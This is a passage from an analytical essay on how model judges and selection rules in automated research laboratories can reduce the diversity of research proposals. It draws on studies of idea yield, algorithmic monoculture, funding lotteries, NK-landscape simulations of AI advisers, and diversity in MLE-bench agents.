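Across 32 topics in eight areas of computer science, *IDEAgent* reports a Yield 3.89 times that of the best baseline, and a Yield above zero on eight times as many topics. The baseline in that second comparison must then have had a Yield above zero on at most four topics. A single idea above the threshold gives a Yield of 1, so none of that baseline's ideas passed on the other 28 or more topics. It failed there mainly because its ideas scored too low, however varied they were. A slightly lower threshold or a more generous judge could therefore change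 the 3.89 a great deal.

Yield is a sensible target for a laboratory, which wants ideas that are both good and different. To find where diversity disappears, researchers would also have to report yield without the quality threshold. In the example, yield without the threshold is 4, so the first judge removes three ideas at a threshold of 8. If it were already 1, the filter would have no diversity to remove.

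### Archive size and variety

Counting the entries in an archive doesn't show how varied they are. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) describes a search for recommendations. Each recommendation pairs an item from a fixed list, such as a company to buy or a paper to read, with a written reason for choosing it. A language model compares each new recommendation with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. If the model considers the recommendation novel, it is added without a quality test. Otherwise it has to beat its nearest neighbour in a comparison where the judge doesn't know which of the two is new.

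Each search ran for 1,000 evaluations. The system had no quality threshold, so the size of the archive depended largely on what the model classified as novel. If its novelty check accepted small variations, the archive would grow without gaining much variety.

A measure of variety can mislead too. Eleven proposals spaced evenly from 0 to 1 on some scale have an average distance of 0.40 between them. With 101 evenly spaced proposals, the average drops to 0.34, although the archive covers much finer differences. Counting entries would instead show a ninefold improvement.

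Ishida and colleagues also compared three versions of their system that use the same archive rule and judging procedure but choose items and write reasons differently. The full version built the largest archive in most settings. Its advantage came entirely from generation, so little can be inferred about the filter from archive size alone.

### The missing experiment

To isolate the filter, researchers would have to do the reverse: hold the proposals fixed and change only the judge and the selection rule. The experiment could run like this:

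1. Collect 1,000 proposals from many agents and freeze the text, so that no later revision can change it.
2. Have people assign each proposal to one of ten niches before any judge sees it, so that a judge's idea of what counts as a kind doesn't affect the count.
3. Have four different judges score every proposal, and apply three rules to each judge's scores: a global threshold, the best five in each niche, and a low bar followed by a lottery. Set each rule so that 50 proposals survive.
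4. Compare the coverage of each set of survivors with the coverage of the original 1,000.
5. Carry out a random sample of the rejected proposals as well as some of the survivors, and measure the results in a way that doesn't depend on any of the judges.

The fourth step would show how much diversity each filter removes. The fifth would show whether the loss matters, since the proposals removed from an emptied niche may all have been weak. If 5% of the rejected proposals in some group would have beaten a typical survivor, testing 60 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing 60 from familiar niches and 60 from unfamiliar ones would take 120 tests. If the researchers drew both samples from the whole pool, they could reuse the results for every judge and rule, since any one filter rejects about 95% of the pool.

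Running 120 tests is affordable for tasks that agents can carry out. In *Beyond Final Scores*, the average cost of model use per task ranged from $3.90 to $89.90, depending on the model. At those prices, 120 tests would cost between about $470 and $10,800, plus the cost of computing for the experiments. Projects that need human researchers would cost far more.

An experiment on a fixed pool of proposals doesn't measure how the proposals that survive the filter affect later ones. Measuring that would need a second experiment that runs several complete searches from the same starting pool, with the same agents, and changes only the judge.

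### Studies that come close

No study here does all of this. *Beyond Brainstorming* (2025) starts the right way, with one model writing 1,000 proposals on 20 topics and two other models scoring them all. The two judges' overall averages were close, at 7.75 and 7.52, but that doesn't show whether they would have kept the same proposals. Human raters then read only the top five proposals on each topic, 100 in all, so the study has no human opinion of the proposals that a filter would have dropped.

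*AIM* has a similar gap in its first round of experiments. The model's instructions are to test the ideas with the highest predicted scores, to validate "the estimator's top predictions". That can expose overrated ideas but not underrated ones. In later rounds the system tries some low-ranked ideas, but a model picks them for being interesting, so they aren't a random sample.

Helmuth and colleagues changed only the filter in their work on evolving computer programs, and variety fell. But their populations evolved under each filter, so the result combines the filter's direct effect with its effect on later generations. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* describes a rerun of a website where people evolved pictures by selecting the ones they liked. In the rerun, AI agents selected the pictures but also produced and published the new ones, so the judge and the generator changed together.

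The nearest match is a test in which Artiles and colleagues tried to predict the research of 2025. They rebuilt their two scoring models using only papers from before 2025, ranked the same 1,143,135 combinations of three concepts with different values of $\beta$, and kept the top 10,000 each time, so only the score differed between lists. They checked which of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers were on each list. For 1,411 of the 2,424, no earlier paper in the collection had contained all three concepts.

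| Weight on unavailability ($\beta$) | Found among 1,013 combinations seen before | Found among 1,411 new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 733 (72%) | 29 (2.1%) |
| 0.4 | 413 (41%) | 40 (2.8%) |
| 0.6 | 15 (1.5%) | 16 (1.1%) |

A score based only on resemblance to earlier papers found most of the familiar combinations and almost none of the new ones. A score with a moderate weight on unavailability found 11 more new combinations but 320 fewer familiar ones. This test also has outcomes for the combinations each score rejected, which most studies of judges lack.

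It still isn't the missing experiment, because the candidates were sets of concepts rather than written proposals and the judge was a small statistical model. New combinations are much harder to predict than old ones, so the low figures in the last column don't measure a bias. A combination counted as a success if somebody published a paper with it in 2025 and as a failure otherwise, so promising combinations that nobody tried counted as failures.

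## When does lost coverage cost discoveries?

A laboratory loses a discovery to an empty niche only if the niche held something useful that the surviving proposals don't supply. Suppose a filter cuts coverage from eight niches to five, about the same loss as in the ten-niche example, and the laboratory runs one project in each covered niche. Suppose also that the projects succeed independently and with the same probability.

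| | 50% chance of success | 5% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Niches are routes to one goal: chance of reaching it with eight, then five | 99.6%, 96.9% | 34%, 23% |
| Niches lead to separate discoveries: expected number with eight, then five | 4, 2.5 | 0.4, 0.25 |

If all eight niches are routes to the same goal, such as a cheaper way to run a language model, losing three hardly matters when most routes work. When few work, the loss removes a third of the chance of reaching the goal. If each niche leads to its own discovery, the laboratory loses three-eighths of its discoveries whether most niches succeed or few do.

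The laboratory could also spend the money it saved on three more projects in the remaining five niches. If projects succeeded or failed independently, it would then do as well as before on a shared goal. Coverage helps with such a goal only because projects of the same kind tend to fail together.

### When a more accurate shared ranking does worse

A shared judge can lower the quality of what a group selects even if it has no typicality bias and is more accurate than the judges it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. In a research version, two laboratories choose one proposal each, in random order, and each takes the available proposal that its ranking puts highest. A laboratory can use a private ranking, whose errors are independent of the other laboratory's, or a shared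 ranking that is more accurate but identical for both.

One way to model a fallible ranking is the Mallows model, which gives a ranking $\pi$ the probability

$$P(\pi) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\phi^{-d(\pi)},$$

where $d(\pi)$ is the number of pairs in the wrong order, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a higher $\phi$ means a more accurate ranking. Take three proposals, A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 1. With $\phi = 2$, a ranking puts A first 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%. With $\phi = 2.2$, it puts A first 60% of the time.

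Suppose the private rankings have $\phi = 2$ and the shared one has $\phi = 2.2$. With private rankings, the first laboratory gets 2.43 on average. If the first takes A, the second picks B over C two-thirds of the time and averages 1.67. If the first takes B, the second averages 2.52, and if the first takes C, 2.67. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the second laboratory's average is 2.05. With the shared ranking, the second laboratory gets the runner-up on the list, which is worth 2.00 on average.

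| | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Total | Chance that one of them takes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private rankings | 2.429 | 2.054 | 4.483 | 88.4% |
| Shared, more accurate ranking | 2.478 | 2.000 | 4.478 | 87.6% |

The shared ranking gives a lower total and a slightly lower chance of funding the best proposal, yet each laboratory has a reason to use it. If the other laboratory already uses it, a laboratory averages 2.239 by joining and 2.227 by keeping a private ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

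Their theorem needs two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent rankings disagree about first place, the top choice of either one is better on average than its own runner-up. A laboratory with an independent ranking therefore gains from making a fresh first choice.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The second laboratory does better when the first has used a less accurate ranking, because a good proposal is more likely to be left.

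If both conditions hold, then for any accuracy of the private rankings there is a more accurate shared ranking that both laboratories would choose and that lowers the total. The proof starts with a shared ranking exactly as accurate as the private ones. By the first condition, this ranking is worse for the second laboratory. The proof then raises the shared ranking's accuracy until a laboratory whose rival uses it is indifferent between it and a private ranking. By the second condition, the total at that point is still lower than with two private rankings, and it stays lower if the accuracy rises a little further.

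The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models of error don't. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model in which the chance of each next pick depends only on the proposals still available, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates and another common distribution of errors where copying the competitor's ranking was better than using an equally accurate independent one.

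The loss can also be tiny. In the example with A, B and C it is about 0.1%, and it disappears once the shared ranking puts A first more than 60.5% of the time, or 61.7% if only the best result counts. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt the objection that a single algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere, but they still consider the loss of information a more compelling objection.

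Some of the model's assumptions suit research proposals. Two laboratories gain little by both carrying out the same project, so once one takes a project, it is effectively unavailable to the other. The argument also applies to a single laboratory that picks two projects. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a hiring committee that can either take the runner-up from today's ranking or meet again tomorrow and rank the remaining candidates again. The committee should meet again if the first condition holds. An automated laboratory could easily do the same by rescoring its pool after each selection.

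But the second ranking helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model also has no niches. It adds up the values of the chosen candidates in the same way whether the projects are nearly identical or very different, so it can't show the value of variety itself.

### Funding projects on a changing landscape

*Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (Avin, 2017) simulates a research topic as a square grid of possible projects, with similar projects on neighbouring tiles. The height of each tile represents the project's significance, and the landscape is made up of hills of random size and position.

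Scientists start on random tiles with grants lasting two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist adds the height of the tile to a running total, moves to the highest neighbouring tile and applies for money to work there. Newcomers on random tiles apply as well, and about one application in five succeeds. Avin compared five ways of choosing among them over 50 simulated years:

| Rule | Who gets a grant |
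|---|---|
| Best | Applicants with the most significant projects, as if the funder knew every height |
| Best visible | Applicants with the most significant projects among those close to past or present work |
| Lottery | Applicants drawn at random |
| Old boys | The original scientists, with no newcomers |
| Triage | Half by the "best visible" rule, half by lottery among projects too unfamiliar to assess |

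"Best visible" stands for peer review. The funder knows the exact height of every tile within two tiles of a funded project and can't choose projects farther away. Avin based this range on Boudreau and colleagues' finding that reviewers mark down very novel proposals. He estimates that projects three tiles apart share only 6% to 25% of their content, which would make the newer one almost impossible to fund.

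Finishing a project reduces its tile in the landscape to zero, since nobody can make the same discovery twice. A major discovery also lowers the surrounding tiles, because similar work is no longer as new, and raises a new hill at a random place, because it opens a new line of research.

On large landscapes, the lottery did much better than "best visible". When finished projects lost their value but nothing else changed, the all-knowing rule did best. With all three changes, the lottery and triage did about as well as the all-knowing rule on large landscapes. Even a funder that knew every project's present value couldn't predict where the next hill would rise or which projects would lose value before their grants ended.

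Always picking the best familiar project can yield less in the long run. Suppose a funder pays for one project at a time and can assess four familiar projects, worth 8, 6, 4 and 2, while the unfamiliar projects, which it can't assess, are worth 4 on average. Funding the best remaining familiar project each round brings the total to 8, 14, 18 and then 20, after which none are left. A lottery among the unfamiliar projects yields an average of 4 a round, so its total is lower for four rounds, equal in the fifth and higher from the sixth. In Avin's model, each new project does make some further tiles visible, but a major discovery also lowers the value of the tiles nearest to it.

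The result depends on how far the funder can see. On a grid of 150 by 150 tiles with all three changes, the lottery beat "best visible" when the funder could see two or three tiles. A longer range helped peer review, though triage kept an advantage even at four or five tiles. Avin found that peer review gave steadier results from one grant to the next when finished projects were the only source of change, but this advantage disappeared with all three changes.

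The model may make peer review look worse than it is. A real judge can usually make some estimate of an unfamiliar proposal, however noisy or biased, but in the model any proposal outside the visible area has no chance. Avin also acknowledges that the model implicitly favours diversity, since discoveries reduce value nearby and create it far away. He averaged only five runs for each rule and warns against basing policy directly on one idealised model.

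The lottery also has an advantage in the simulation that it may not have in a laboratory of AI agents. Newcomers in the simulation appear anywhere on the grid, so a random draw explores all of it, but real agents' proposals, like applications to the funders' lotteries, may cluster in a few areas.

### Uniform and personal advice on a rugged problem

Avin's scientists can always climb to the top of the nearest hill. How many separate hills a problem has, and so how easily a search gets stuck, is what an NK landscape controls. It treats a research strategy as $N$ yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on $K$ of the others. The strategy's fitness is the average contribution of its decisions,

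$$f(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi_i(d_i;\,S_i),$$

where $S_i$ stands for the $K$ other decisions that affect decision $i$.

With two decisions that affect each other ($N = 2$, $K = 1$), the landscape could look like this:

| Method | Dataset | Contribution of method | Contribution of dataset | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Old | New | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
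| New | Old | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| New | New | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A team that uses the old method on the old dataset and changes one thing at a time will stay at this local optimum, because changing only the method or only the dataset makes things worse. This couldn't happen with $K = 0$, since the team could improve each decision separately. Landscapes with a higher $K$ generally have more local optima and are called rugged.

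*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses such landscapes to study what happens when a scientific community relies on an AI adviser. Each community has 100 researchers working on a problem with 20 decisions. The AI can advise on ten of these, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a trial. Each researcher has the expertise to change only some of the 20.

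In each round, a researcher has a small chance of looking at their most successful contact and copying that contact's whole strategy if it is better. Otherwise, the researcher either asks the AI or tries changing one decision without it, and again keeps only improvements. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often researchers asked the AI and how separate the AI's ten decisions were from the rest of the problem. They measured this separateness as modularity, the share of dependencies that stay within the same group of ten, counting each decision's dependence on itself. With $K = 9$, a modularity of 0.8 means that, on average, eight of a decision's ten dependencies lie within its own group.

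They compared three main kinds of adviser:

- **Uniform.** The AI tells everyone to copy its ten decisions from the most successful researcher in the community.
- **Randomised.** The AI copies the ten decisions from a researcher drawn at random from the top tenth.
- **Personalised.** The AI finds the one decision among its ten whose change would help this particular researcher most.

Uniform advice improved final results when modularity was at least 0.8, especially if researchers used it sparingly. At 0.7 or below, it helped negligibly at best and made results worse when they used it often, because decisions that worked with one researcher's other choices didn't suit another's. It reduced the diversity of strategies during the search by 25% on average. Diversity also fell considerably on highly modular problems, but the loss wasn't always harmful there because the community was often converging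 on better strategies.

The effect of uniform advice also depended on the researchers' own abilities. When each could change only five of the 20 decisions, the advice brought quick gains that partly lasted. When each could change 15, the early gains often turned into losses by the end, because the advice led communities to settle before they had explored long enough to find better strategies.

When the two halves of the problem were completely separate, randomised advice kept its benefits at high rates of use and slightly outperformed personalised advice. It didn't help on tightly connected problems, because it only varied which unsuitable advice each researcher got. Personalised advice did help on those problems, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased diversity. To check that personalised advice helped because it fit a researcher's other decisions, Fazelpour and colleagues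 tested an adviser that also copied all ten decisions from someone else, but chose the set that best suited the person asking. This adviser did substantially better than uniform advice.

Personalised advice was less useful when the two halves were completely separate, partly because researchers then learned nothing about the other half from time spent on the AI's half. The advice worked better when researchers focused their own exploration on decisions the AI couldn't advise on.

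This personalised adviser is very idealised. It has full information about each researcher's strategy and the exact effect of every change it considers, although a version that made errors did only slightly worse. The researchers also recognise bad advice immediately, so they lose only one round to it.

The AI in this study advises researchers and doesn't filter proposals. A filter could do more damage than uniform advice, because researchers can ignore advice but a rejected proposal goes no further. However, a filter wouldn't push anyone to rewrite a proposal to match the current leader. Nearly every simulated community also ends up with a single strategy. Diversity in this model is useful only for finding a better final strategy, and having several good ones at the end adds no value.

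### Idea diversity in machine learning competitions

Real agents show a similar benefit from diversity, at least on tasks with a measured score. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) studied about 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle machine learning competitions. An agent writes and runs code for each competition and gets a medal if its score on test data would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

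They looked at the first ideas that an agent drafted for each task, at most five, and recorded the type of model it planned to train. Diversity was the entropy of these types,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of ideas that use type $j$. Eight equally common types give an entropy of 3, and sixteen give 4. Across runs of the whole benchmark, entropy correlated with the share of attempts that won a medal at 0.57. With the average normalised score, which doesn't depend on medal cut-offs, the correlation was 0.72.

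The runs formed two clusters, though. Agents built on o3 or one of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were more diverse and won more medals than agents built on three other models. They tried an average of 3.5 types of model per task, compared with 2.8 for the other agents. The stronger models may simply have been better at thinking of alternatives and at writing code.

To separate the two, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran an experiment with one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks. The normal agents saw descriptions of their earlier drafts and had instructions to vary their ideas and move from simple to more complex ones. The low-diversity agents had instructions to produce similar ideas instead. The normal agents tried at most two types of model on 40% of tasks, and the low-diversity agents did so on 70%. With the low-diversity instructions, the share of attempts that won a medal fell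 from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

About half of that drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use the same model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. So a good part of the benefit of diversity came from having alternatives when the agent couldn't implement an approach. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this to matter less as agents get better at coding, and exploring different solutions to matter more.

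The low-diversity agents in the experiment also lost the instruction to try more complex ideas, so some of the medals may have depended on complexity rather than variety. Raising the model's sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, had no clear effect on medals.

### Why a known score may not represent open research

In a Kaggle competition, an agent can try five ideas, measure each on held-out data and keep the best. Diversity helps here because the measurements reliably identify good ideas, and a bad idea only wastes some computing time.

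Open-ended research often lacks an agreed measure of performance. *MLR-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on open-ended machine learning research, scores their work by the average rating from two model judges. If those judges favoured typical work, a wider range of ideas could look like wasted effort even if it led to better science. *Dolphin* (2025) favours experiments over ratings, but experiments also need an agreed measure.

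The competitions could also overstate the value of coverage because the niches in the MLE-bench study are established types of model, such as decision trees and neural networks, and many of them are known to work on problems like these. An unfamiliar research direction is much more likely to be a dead end.

Competition results could understate how much lost coverage reduces discoveries. Each competition has one goal, so once an agent has a winning entry, a different entry that scores slightly lower adds nothing. But a laboratory that finds both a faster training method and a proof of why an old one works has two results, and it would lose the proof if its filter removed all proofs.

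### Where coverage matters most

Coverage matters most when a laboratory can run many tests. Suppose each kind of project has a 20% chance of being workable, and each test within a workable kind has a 50% chance of success. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

| Number of tests | All of one kind | Each of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 19% |
| 4 | 19% | 34% |
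| 8 | 20% | 57% |

A varied archive gives no advantage if the laboratory can fund only one test. With eight tests, it nearly triples the chance of success, because repeated attempts at an unworkable kind all fail, as they did with T5. The advantage also depends on how often tests of a workable kind succeed. If only 5% did, eight tests would give a 7.7% chance of success when spread across kinds and 6.7% when concentrated on one. Spreading the tests would then help little, and the laboratory would need to persist with each direction.

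On a smooth problem, agents can eventually recover what a filter has removed by making small improvements to the surviving proposals, but on a rugged problem they may not be able to. In the example with two decisions, a laboratory whose filter removed every proposal combining the new method with the new dataset couldn't get from 0.6 to 0.9 through improvements that change one decision at a time.

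The time horizon matters because exploration usually yields less at first. In the example of the four familiar projects, a laboratory that had to report after three rounds would do better to take the best of them, finishing with 18 instead of the 12 it would get from the lottery. Over ten rounds, it would get 20 by taking the best and 40 from the lottery.

Finally, coverage matters more when the judge's predictions are uncertain, particularly in the unfamiliar niches whose proposals it screens out. Avin's lottery had an advantage only when the funder's view was limited, and private rankings lost theirs once the shared ranking's lead in accuracy grew slightly. A laboratory therefore has little reason to keep proposals in every niche if it is tuning a well-understood algorithm, can do only three runs and has a judge that predicts their results well.
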